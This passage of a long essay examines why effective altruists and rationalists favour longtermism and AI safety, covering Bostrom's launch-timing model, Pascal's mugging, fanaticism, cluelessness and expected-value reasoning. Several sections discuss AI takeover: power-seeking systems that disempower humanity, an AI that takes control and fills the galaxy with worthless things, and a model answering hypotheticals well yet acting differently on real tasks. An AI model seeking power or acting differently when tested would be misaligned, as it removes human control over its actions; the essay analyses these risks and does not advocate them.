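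Lifland also questioned Alexander's remark about the $30 million. If $30 million lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth, lowering it by 0.01% would cost $3 billion. Someone had proposed a fund in the hope of doing that for between $100 million and $1 billion. The top of that range is still a third of $3 billion, so it isn't obvious that $30 million buys much more than a millionth.

Alexander replied that nobody compares such numbers to decide between protecting their family and giving chickens bigger cages. He also said that his own longtermism, such as it was, came down to a feeling that human extinction "would be extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland pointed out that the original post hadn't mentioned this. He felt it was somewhat dishonest to use an argument about present lives to recruit people to work on preventing extinction if the recruiters were relying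 on more than that argument.

This feeling separates the two reasons. Yglesias adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit and compares a nuclear war that kills 99.9% of humanity with one that kills everybody. If only present lives count, killing everybody is only a thousandth worse. Someone who thinks it is vastly worse must care about the people who would have descended from the survivors, or about the survival of humanity itself. Alexander had made a case that didn't depend on future generations, but he apparently cared about them anyway.

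Yglesias answered Lifland differently, by doubting that most people need to rank causes. He writes five columns a week, and another one about AI would do little good, so he writes about AI when he has something to say and gives 10% of his newsletter's subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund. This makes sense for a columnist, whose time and money have different uses, but a donor with $4,500 still has to decide where to send it.

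### Why MacAskill led with longtermism

MacAskill agreed with Alexander that the danger is close. He wrote that a sane world would do far more about it even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he preferred to promote weak longtermism. He wasn't convinced that talking about extinction was more persuasive, because message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities had found that the public liked both ideas about equally. In those tests, AI ranked last among about ten dangers that people might want their government to prepare for.

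His main reason was that he wanted to promote a goal rather than a means to it. A campaigner who wants to spare animals might tell people to eat less meat for their health, but they might then switch from beef to chicken, which requires killing many more animals. Similarly, people who work on AI safety only to stay alive might lose interest if AI progress slowed. They might also ignore dangers that wouldn't kill anyone, such as an AI that obeys its makers and makes their mistaken values permanent.

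MacAskill also worried that some of them would want AI sooner. If advanced AI goes well, it might cure aging and let the present generation live for centuries. Someone who cares only about that generation might decide this is worth a small risk of extinction and join the people who want to speed AI up.

### A ten-year delay

Suppose an AI that could prevent every death is ready today, and governments are considering whether to spend ten years making it safer. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay costs 600 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. If only they count, the delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by

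600 million / 8.2 billion = 7.3 percentage points

Counting future people makes the delay much easier to justify.

| Lives that extinction would cost | Reduction in risk needed to justify the delay |
| --- | --- |
| 8.2 billion (people now alive) | 7.3 percentage points |
| 10¹¹ (about a thousand years' worth) | 0.6 percentage points |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.0006 percentage points |
| 10²⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ percentage points |

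If the delay would lower the risk from 10% to 5%, someone who counts only present people should oppose it and a longtermist should support it. Someone who looks only a thousand years ahead, a short time by longtermist standards, should also support it.

The example assumes that the AI would end all deaths at once, although real treatments would take years to reach everyone. It also counts each death the same, which is reasonable if the AI would give everybody a very long life. If it only gave old people a few more years, the delay would do much less harm. The example further assumes that nearly everyone who would die during the delay is alive now, and that the delay has no side effects, such as a war over who is cheating. A longtermist also loses something by starting ten years late, but ten years is only 0.001% of a million-year future.

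The calculation also treats the benefits as certain. If there is an even chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it now saves only half as many lives on average, and the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 4 percentage points. Because the risk can't fall below zero, someone who counts only present people and puts the risk under 7% should reject the delay, however much safety research it would allow.

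Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through the same question in much more detail, also counting only people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when

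(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models let people wait while the technology becomes safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk but also lets more people die, and the best time to launch is when these effects balance. If m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety research lowers the risk, his formula implies launching once the risk has fallen to

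(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining extinction risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, people should stop waiting once the risk falls to about 19%. That takes about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%. A longtermist would strongly object to accepting a 19% chance of extinction when a few more years of work could lower it.

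But a constant death rate of 1 in 40, though it gives the right average lifespan, exaggerates deaths during a short wait. It implies that 22% of people die within ten years, when the true figure is about 7 or 8%. At today's actual death rate, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk is about 6%. The present population will die faster as it ages, so for longer waits the answer is somewhere between the results for the two rates.

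When Bostrom also considers discounting, a better quality of life after AI and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, the best delay usually remains modest unless the risk starts very high. He suggests developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, since researchers will learn most about its safety once they have the system to study. He adds that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

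In 2003 Bostrom calculated that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He hasn't retracted this. His new paper leaves future generations for later work, and he wrote in the LessWrong discussion of it that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct.

Oliver Habryka said on LessWrong, which he runs, that he saw little more reason to plan from this point of view than from a sociopath's. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another commenter replied that most people do care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But he also put the danger in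 personal terms, since he is 58 and wonders whether AI will keep him from reaching 65.

Habryka's reaction is evidence against the idea that rationalists worry about AI only for the sake of people now alive. When a respected philosopher showed that concern for those people could favor building AI quickly, Habryka objected on behalf of humanity's future. We can't tell from a few comments how many other rationalists would do the same.

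### The reasons people give now

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists their explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and no existing plan will prevent this. None of these premises is about future generations. Lawfare's review found the case unproven because it depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would defeat us, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. These are all questions of fact, as Yglesias would expect. Former officials of the White House National Security Council endorsed the book on a page of its website called *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking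 about extinction?*, and they could do so without holding any view about the far future.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, with no end date. They think extinction is almost certain without a ban, so they can defend it even by Bostrom's 97% standard. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and still supports a fifty-year ban can't defend it by that standard. Most people now alive would die before the ban ended, so she must be counting people who aren't born yet.

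Effective altruists were also giving AI more attention. In March 2025 they discussed an announcement that the careers charity 80,000 Hours was "shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI". A charity can make that change because it expects AGI soon, without changing its ethical views.

Longtermists now depend heavily on AI risk to show that their view has practical consequences. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the common argument that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will probably seek it and may take control from humanity. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show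 that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o answered that it wouldn't give everyone tumors to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, since a system can give the right answer to a hypothetical question and behave differently when it has a task to finish.

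He concludes that doubts about AI also weaken the practical case for longtermism and make work on poverty or global health more attractive, because many longtermists say that AI is the largest existential risk of this century. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, for example, AI safety is the only intervention that beats bednets on every estimate of the future population. Lower estimates of AI risk would weaken the case for AI safety based on present lives even more, so concern for present people and concern for future people are both reasons to prefer AI safety mainly when the risk is large. If the risk were a hundred times smaller than Lifland assumed, saving a present life through AI safety would cost $37,500, and only someone who counted future people would have reason to prefer it to nets.

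MacAskill has moved further from the case Alexander wanted him to make. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he urges effective altruists to do much more than prevent a takeover as they help society through the arrival of AGI. His list includes the welfare of AI systems, their character, their power to persuade people, and the danger that a few humans will use them to seize control. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, he argued against aiming for any particular utopia, because nobody knows what the best future would be like and locking in today's best guess could make its mistakes permanent.

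Other longtermists have moved the same way. In May 2026 the effective altruist Michelle Hutchinson asked, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* The shift puzzled her because preventing extinction still seemed the surest way to affect the very long run. She suggested several causes. AI systems understand what people want better than many had expected. AI is advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to stop them. The United States government also seems less committed to the separation of powers. One commenter thought that effective altruists had focused unusually heavily on extinction two or three years earlier, and remembered more talk of positive visions for the future a decade ago.

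MacAskill replied that AI safety had never really been about extinction in the relevant sense. He thinks some humans would probably survive if AI took control, because keeping them alive would take almost none of its resources. In his view, civilization would spread to the stars whether or not AI took control, so "AI safety is about who we want to guide the future". He thinks there is a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He thinks it more likely than not that some event by then will meaningfully change how good the long-term future is, but he is less confident that anyone can predict whether the change will be for better or worse.

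MacAskill also reported a survey from a meeting on existential security that February. When asked where to send a highly capable person, respondents ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, AI systems that seek power second, and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they might not be typical. He estimates that effective altruists and AI safety researchers still put 10 to 100 times as much money and work into AI safety as into preventing this concentration of power.

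A longtermist and someone who just wants to live can disagree about a future in which nobody dies. Suppose an AI takes over, keeps everyone healthy and comfortable for centuries, and fills the galaxy with something worthless. People who care only about those alive today might prefer this to the world we have, while MacAskill would consider it a disaster. Before any AI takes over, both sides could still support many of the same policies, such as the two Hutchinson mentions, a pause in AI development and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

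Hutchinson was inclined to prioritize dangers short of extinction somewhat more than she used to. But she worried that she was partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist" among longtermists without fully understanding the reasons for it.

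## Whether expected value reasoning forces the longtermist conclusion

Longtermists who disagree about which dangers matter most compare them in much the same way, by multiplying what is at stake by the probability of making a difference. Effective altruists and rationalists both learn to reason this way, and someone who uses this method to evaluate bednets may find it hard not to apply it to the next hundred trillion people. But Yudkowsky, who taught the method to many rationalists, also described a case in which he rejected its conclusion.

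### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who asks him for five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he refuses. The arrows are a compact way to write enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger still, beyond any useful comparison.

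The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if $4,000 of bednets saves one life, $5 saves 0.00125 lives, so paying him has the higher expected value whenever

p × N > 0.00125

where N is the number of people he threatens and p is the probability that paying will save them. Someone who puts p at 10⁻²⁰ should refuse if he threatens a billion people and pay if he threatens 10¹⁸. He can always name a bigger number.

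Yudkowsky's difficulty is that bigger threats don't become less believable fast enough to offset the greater number of victims. He had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which every extra bit in the shortest computer program for a hypothesis halves its probability. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the stranger can threaten an unimaginable number of victims with little loss of probability.

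Yudkowsky considered giving a lower probability to any hypothesis that would take a vast amount of computing to simulate. This would solve the problem, but under the same rule we should suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. A commenter suggested that paying could just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and with a number this large, even a very small imbalance is enough to favor paying.

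Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI without his reluctance would follow the calculation. He later said that people who work on existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities of large effects.

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* denies that longtermists usually rely on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs, and compares their work to voting. A single vote has almost no chance of deciding an election, but many votes together do decide it. How well this comparison works depends on what many donors could achieve together. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI imply that a billion dollars lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, while Lifland's imply that $3 billion lowers it by one in 1,000. These probabilities are small,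 but people wear seat belts to guard against a much smaller chance of dying on any one trip. A donor can take probabilities of this size seriously and still dismiss the mugger's far smaller ones, provided she can explain where she draws the line.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the principle behind the mugging "fanaticism". *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. If value has no upper limit, expected value theory implies this, because εV is greater than v whenever V is greater than v/ε.

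Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000, which would certainly save one life if she spent it on bednets. She could instead fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but there is a tiny chance that her donation, and only hers, will allow infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson feels that she should buy the nets, but he doesn't trust the feeling because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

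Fanaticism has few defenders, and Wilkinson notes that even they usually accept it only because expected value theory implies it. He offers an argument that doesn't assume the theory. Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism and thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain, no matter how many lives it might save. Wilkinson asks what she would say about a smaller certain good, such as saving one person.

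Suppose someone says that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people, however large, isn't better than saving 1,000 for certain. She might still think that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some huge number V is better than saving one person for certain. But if we multiply both numbers of people by 1,000, the choice is between a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 1,000 × V people and saving 1,000 for certain, and she has already said that this gamble isn't better. So her ranking changes when the stakes grow, although the two choices have the same structure.

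Or perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of lives, however many, is no better than any certain good, even one as small as curing a headache. Then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as we like, such that no number of lives at the lower probability is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

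The donor's best reply is to accept that scale matters. The altruist in the earlier example, whose utility levels off at ten billion lives, already accepts this. Wilkinson objects that although a second apple may be worth less than the first, one unit of moral value can't be worth less than another. The altruist can answer that she agrees about the value and is only being cautious about risk. That answer is reasonable, but it leads to a strange result about history.

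Suppose her utility depends on the total number n of good lives that ever exist, again by the formula u(n) = n / (1 + n/10¹⁰). She can add a billion lives for certain or take a 15% chance of adding ten billion.

| Good lives in the past | Utility gained from a billion lives for certain | Expected gain from the gamble | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 909 million | 750 million | The certain billion |
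| 100 billion | 8.2 million | 11.4 million | The gamble |

If a donor rejects fanaticism, her choice can depend on how many people lived good lives in the past, although nothing she does can affect them. She may need to study ancient Egypt before she donates. She can avoid this by counting only the lives she affects, but then she no longer judges an outcome by how good the world is as a whole. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may also have to turn down options that they already know they would prefer if they learned more. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines both arguments, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the one about Egypt against Russell's objections.

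### The devil's tickets

Nick Beckstead, one of the early longtermists, and the philosopher Teruji Thomas show that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. In their main example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so she accepts them all. After 50,000 trades, her ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

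Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any theory of how to rank such gambles must have at least one of three faults:

- It is reckless. For any certain good, it prefers an arbitrarily tiny chance of something large enough. (This is nearly the same as fanaticism.)
- It is timid. At some point it refuses a tiny drop in probability, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
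- It is non-transitive. It ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

The proof follows the story. If she is never timid, she always has a trade worth making, and repeated trades can make the probability as low as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness.

Each fault is serious. A timid donor may have to study Egypt before deciding where to give. A non-transitive donor could accept every trade and then pay to get her first ticket back, after which the devil could start the trades again. Suppose a reckless donor is offered a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads, saving two lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, but any actual result is finite. So whatever she wins, she would rather give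 it up and play again, and she knows this before the first toss. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a reckless donor will prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good, which would leave her choosing among religions and theories of positronium instead of funding AI safety.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from other premises. He argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

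These results concern probabilities approaching zero, and longtermists don't have to go that far. The chance that the devil's ticket succeeds falls to one in 100,000 after about 11,500 trades and to 10⁻¹² after about 27,600. On Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures, those are the changes in probability that a billion dollars and $100 would make, respectively. A timid donor could stop trading later than that and still fund AI safety. According to an EA Forum summary of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill nonetheless consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism.

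### The train to crazy town

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of transformative AI Alexander used, described this to 80,000 Hours as a "train to crazy town". At Open Philanthropy, where she worked, separate teams made longtermist and neartermist grants. She said the neartermist team tries to be the best utilitarian economists they can be, and the longtermist team the best utilitarian philosophers. Both board the train, but the neartermists get off when the argument about astronomical numbers of future people would leave them working only on existential risk. The longtermists stay on, and there may be further stops after that one.

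The philosopher Thomas Hurka described a button that, when pressed, has a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press raises expected value by 2%, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximizes expected value should keep pressing. After ten presses, the expected value is up by 22%, and the chance that anything still exists is about one in 840. Most longtermists refuse this gamble, but Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded longtermist causes and later went to prison for fraud, said he would accept one like it.

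Peter McLaughlin doubts that anyone can get off consistently. *Getting on a different train* (2022), his essay on the EA Forum, adapts an argument that the economist Tyler Cowen published in 1996. It concerns moral theories that meet four conditions:

- The theory can compare any two options. (Cowen calls this "universal domain".)
- Utility counts, meaning that more wellbeing makes an option better if everything else is equal.
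- Other values, such as loyalty or respect for rights, can sometimes outweigh any amount of utility.
- Scale keeps mattering, so extra utility doesn't become practically worthless once there is enough of it.

McLaughlin thinks effective altruists want all four. They want to care about numbers without letting numbers override everything else. To see why they can't have them all, suppose option A is far better than option B in every respect except utility, and call the size of A's advantage G. Now add utility to B, one unit at a time, and let the first unit add w₁ to B's value, the second w₂ and so on. B becomes the better option when

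w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ > G

If this eventually happens for every G, no matter how large, utility can override every other value, and the third condition fails. If it never happens for some G, the sum has a ceiling, so each new unit must count for less and less, and the fourth condition fails. The value of a unit also has to fall quickly, as in the hiccups example, because a slow fall doesn't keep the sum under a ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes every ceiling, though it takes about 270 million terms to pass 20.

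A commenter suggested absolute prohibitions, such as a rule against killing that no benefit can outweigh. McLaughlin agreed that the proof doesn't apply to rules with infinite weight. But Hurka's button doesn't involve murder or lying, and a rule against ever risking human life would rule out most of what people do. Another commenter noted that some ways of balancing several moral theories prevent any one from dominating. McLaughlin replied that these methods either fail with unlimited options or don't compare everything, which violates his first condition.

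McLaughlin would drop it too. He is a little over 60% confident that some values can't be compared by any general rule, so people have to use judgment in particular cases. Cowen similarly treats utilitarianism as a theory for mid-sized questions, such as whether rent control works, and not for infinite ethics. McLaughlin admits that this doesn't tell us where to stop. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he says it can be principled to insist on drawing a line somewhere, even if there is no principled reason to draw it in any particular place.

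McLaughlin's argument is sound, but it affects longtermism less directly than it may seem to. It concerns conflicts between utility and other values, whereas a donor choosing between bednets and AI safety is usually comparing lives with lives. It also depends on adding utility without limit, and a theory that caps utility might set the cap well above the value of 10¹⁴ lives. So McLaughlin gives good reason to think that people who stop will have to give up something attractive, but not that stopping before existential risk means giving up more than stopping after it.

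### Adjusting the estimate

In 2011, while running GiveWell, Karnofsky proposed a way to avoid the longtermist conclusion, though he later came to put great weight on AI himself. He cross-posted *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* to LessWrong partly as an answer to Pascal's mugging. He accepted maximizing expected value but objected that donors treat a rough estimate as if it were the expected value, when they should first combine it with what they know about projects in general.

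Suppose the true values of projects follow a normal curve (the familiar bell shape) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A donor has an estimate e for one project, with a standard error of s. By Bayes's rule, the probability that its true value is x is proportional to

exp(−x²/2) × exp(−(e − x)²/2s²)

The first factor is larger for values that are common among projects, and the second for values close to the estimate. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where

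−x + (e − x)/s² = 0

Solving for x gives

x = e / (1 + s²)

If the estimate is 100 and its standard error is 10, the donor should expect 100/101, or about 1, which is about a hundredth of the estimate.

The mugger's case is even weaker because his claim is a pure guess, so its error is at least as large as the claim itself. If the error s equals the claim e, the formula gives roughly 1/e, so she should expect less the more he promises.

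When applied to longtermism, the result depends heavily on the assumption that project values follow a bell curve. Under Karnofsky's assumptions, the chance that any project has a true value of 100 or more is about one in 10²¹⁷⁴, and nobody could know that the chance is that small. If instead one project in 1,000 is exceptional, with a value around 100, the result changes. An ordinary project would almost never receive an estimate of 100 when the error is 10, so a project that does is almost certainly exceptional, and its adjusted value is about 99 instead of 1.

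That overcorrects, because some estimates are blunders. If one estimate in 100 is a blunder, then 100,000 projects include about 100 exceptional ones and about 1,000 ordinary ones with blundered estimates. If both groups are equally likely to produce an estimate near 100, the chance that this project is exceptional is one in 11, and the adjusted value is about 9. So a donor needs to ask how often projects are this good, and how often people who claim so are mistaken.

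On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. If we measure projects in units of what the nets achieve and allow an error of 400, Karnofsky's bell curve shrinks that 4,000 to 0.025, which makes the nets far better. If we instead give the estimate a one-in-11 chance of being right, AI safety is still more than 300 times as good. Karnofsky said that his adjustment doesn't defeat existential risk charities in general, only those with no good argument that their work will succeed. This seems right, so the adjustment is more a reason to ask for evidence than to reject existential risk charities outright.

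### Dividing the money

Open Philanthropy's solution, which it called worldview diversification, was to split its money among competing views. A funder who is unsure whether to prioritize present people, animals or the far future gives each view a budget and spends it on whatever ranks highest under that view.

The alternative is to multiply across moral views as well as across outcomes, which philosophers call maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Suppose a donor with $10,000 is 99% confident in neartermism and gives longtermism only a 1% credence. If longtermists say that AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets, and the two views measure value on the same scale, then AI safety is worth at least

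0.01 × 4,000 = 40

times as much as the nets, and she should give it everything. She would do the same at any credence above one in 4,000. Beckstead and Thomas show that this is quite general. Anyone who handles moral uncertainty this way, and gives any credence at all to a reckless theory, has to be reckless herself. Under worldview diversification, the same donor gives AI safety $100.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends this approach in *The train to crazy town* (2026). He pictures the donor dividing her resources among subagents, one for each worldview she finds credible. He accepts that an ideal reasoner might do better by multiplying, but people make mistakes they can't detect in long chains of argument, and their gut reactions often contain information that is hard to put into a model. Dividing her money means the donor loses only a small share if she has been taken in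 by a bad argument, and still gives something to causes that most people wrongly ignore if she has been too conventional.

Chappell admits that the shares are somewhat arbitrary. He would set them by credibility alone, since giving more to worldviews with higher stakes could let those worldviews swamp the rest again. He also has no formula for deciding which worldviews are credible enough to get a share, so the donor must use her own judgment to rule out the mugger's claim.

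In the comments, one reader argued that a donor who uses expected value reasoning would diversify anyway, because each cause does less good per dollar as it receives more. Another replied that almost no one in effective altruism has enough money for that to matter. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) directed over $1 billion in 2025, or about 0.001% of annual world output.

Society already spends far more on present people than on the distant future, so if diversification is a policy for society as a whole, one more donor might balance the portfolio best by giving everything to a neglected longtermist cause. Chappell accepts this. He also thinks that giving speculative causes nothing is the extreme position, because it requires near certainty that they don't matter. Worldview diversification therefore lets a donor keep buying bednets, but gives her little support if she wants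 to ignore the far future completely.

### Cluelessness

Some neartermists say they ignore the far future because nobody can predict it. Greaves examined this kind of ignorance in a 2016 paper. It is also a problem for the case for bednets, because distributing them has far-future effects that nobody can predict either.

Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. Helping someone across a road is a simple case. It delays a few drivers, which may change when their children are conceived and so who is born for the rest of history. But you have no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future peacemaker, so it seems reasonable to let these possibilities cancel. Cluelessness is complex when there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, may change population size, economic growth and the stability of governments.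 Each could make the long run better or worse, and there is evidence for both.

Suppose $4,000 of bednets saves one child and, through these indirect effects, changes the risk of extinction by up to 10⁻¹³ in either direction. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the indirect effects are worth between −10 and +10 lives. The donation's total value is then between −9 and +11 lives, so the one life that GiveWell can measure doesn't settle whether the donation does good.

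The effect of donating to AI safety is no clearer. On the earlier figures, the same $4,000 might save the equivalent of 4,000 lives. But safety research can also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. If the resulting harm could be just as large, the donation's effect ranges from the equivalent of 4,000 lives saved to 4,000 lives lost. A donor who refuses to pick a number within these ranges can't say which donation is better, or whether either is better than keeping her money. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that, on one plausible rule for such cases, effective altruists can't justify many of their usual rankings of causes.

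She could instead assume that the unknown effects cancel out, as she does at the roadside. The nets are then worth one life again, which is GiveWell's figure. But if she thinks that safety research is even slightly more likely to help than to backfire, say 51% to 49%, the AI donation is worth 0.02 × 4,000 = 80 lives, and the longtermist's comparison again favors it. Greaves has suggested that cluelessness may even favor longtermism, since longtermists try to choose projects for their long-run effects, while neartermists leave those effects to luck.

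Cluelessness therefore blocks longtermism without also undermining the case for the nets only if the donor has another reason to ignore the nets' distant effects. A strict person-affecting view would give her one, because most of the people affected in the distant future would not otherwise have existed. So would a belief that she owes more to people she can identify than to the world as a whole. Both are moral views, and she would need to hold such a view before she could use her ignorance as a reason to consider only the near-term effects.

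### A tendency and a choice

Calculating expected value doesn't logically commit a person to longtermism. She can follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms while limiting how much future lives count, or calculate carefully and conclude that nothing she could fund would help the far future. But if she counts future lives equally and without limit, and believes that money can predictably lower the risk of extinction even a little, work on the far future will usually have a much higher expected value than the alternatives. She can then avoid the longtermist conclusion only by adding something to the calculation. Many effective altruists and rationalists hold those values and beliefs, so they tend strongly toward longtermism.

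Longtermists also choose where to stop following expected value reasoning. Someone who funds AI safety but won't pay the mugger or press Hurka's button has declined to follow it all the way, so she can't fault the neartermist merely for stopping too. She has to argue that the evidence for her own projects is good enough to justify following it further than the neartermist does.

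## Whether the two movements reached longtermism independently

Many effective altruists and rationalists follow expected value reasoning as far as AI safety and stop there. An outsider might take their agreement as evidence that this is the right place to stop. That evidence is stronger if each group reached its judgment independently.

### What a second endorsement is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks longtermism is 20% likely to be true, which is odds of 1 to 4. She also thinks that a careful movement would accept it 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each independent endorsement then triples her odds, so two of them bring her to

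1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4

which is a probability of 69%. If the second movement would have copied the first whatever it decided, only one endorsement counts, and her odds rise to 3/4, a probability of 43%.

Real movements are usually only partly independent. Suppose the second movement has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise judges for itself. It then also endorses longtermism 80% of the time if longtermism is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 60% of the time if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Its endorsement raises her odds by only a third, from 3/4 to 1.

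| Chance that the second movement merely copies | Outsider's credence after both endorse longtermism |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 69% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 43% |

An even chance of copying removes about three-quarters of what the second endorsement would have added.

Even if effective altruists and rationalists reached longtermism independently, they could have made the same mistake. If expected value reasoning goes wrong when probabilities are very small, each movement could have gone wrong separately. Their convergence would then be natural, but it would be poor evidence for longtermism.

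One movement's agreement with longtermism can still be informative if it got the idea from the other. A mathematician who checks a colleague's proof didn't discover it, but she might have found an error. Who thought of the argument first matters, but less than whether the people who heard it later would have rejected a bad one.

### The opera and the far future

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, warns about agreement that looks too convenient in his well-known essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In its example, Oliver tells Eleanor that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she is more interested in human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

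Oliver is probably wrong. If the two standards were unrelated and there were 1,000 charities, the best one for the arts would have a one in 1,000 chance of also being the best for welfare. The chance is higher if charities that do well by one standard tend to do well by the other, but it usually remains low. Fast runners can often throw a long way, yet the fastest runner is unlikely to be the best thrower, because top athletes specialize and somebody among the many people who run almost as fast will probably throw better. Lewis allows that one option is more likely to be best by both standards if there are few options, the standards are very closely related, or a few options are far better than the rest.

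He mainly criticizes effective altruists who accept the overwhelming importance of the far future and then conclude that the best way to help it is to keep giving to the poverty or animal charities they already supported.

Lewis's argument doesn't apply directly to an agreement between two movements, because it is about one option that supposedly comes first by two different standards. If two groups use the same standard, we should expect them to choose the same option, and most effective altruists and altruistic rationalists have roughly the same goal, which is to improve as many lives as possible.

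The warning does apply to some individuals. Yudkowsky had been working on AI since 2000, and he later argued that work on AI was also the best use of a charitable donation. That looks a lot like Oliver and the opera. Lewis doesn't give an example like Yudkowsky. He admits that he couldn't think of good ones among far-future causes, and suggests that his own bias may be the reason.

Even if Oliver is biased, he could be right. Lewis compares him to a Christian apologist arguing for God's existence. Listeners should discount the apologist's arguments, which probably rely on selected evidence, but they can't infer that God doesn't exist. Lewis also suggests ways to check for bias. One is to see whether people who encountered the opera before they thought about human welfare make Oliver's claim more often than people who did the reverse. Another is to see whether good thinkers tend to move toward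 a view or away from it.

By these tests, the most useful evidence would come from someone who was committed to proven charities first, heard the case for AI safety later and had strong reasons to resist it. Karnofsky fits this description much better than Ord, because Ord had discussed existential risk with Bostrom years before he launched Giving What We Can.

### Contact from 2009

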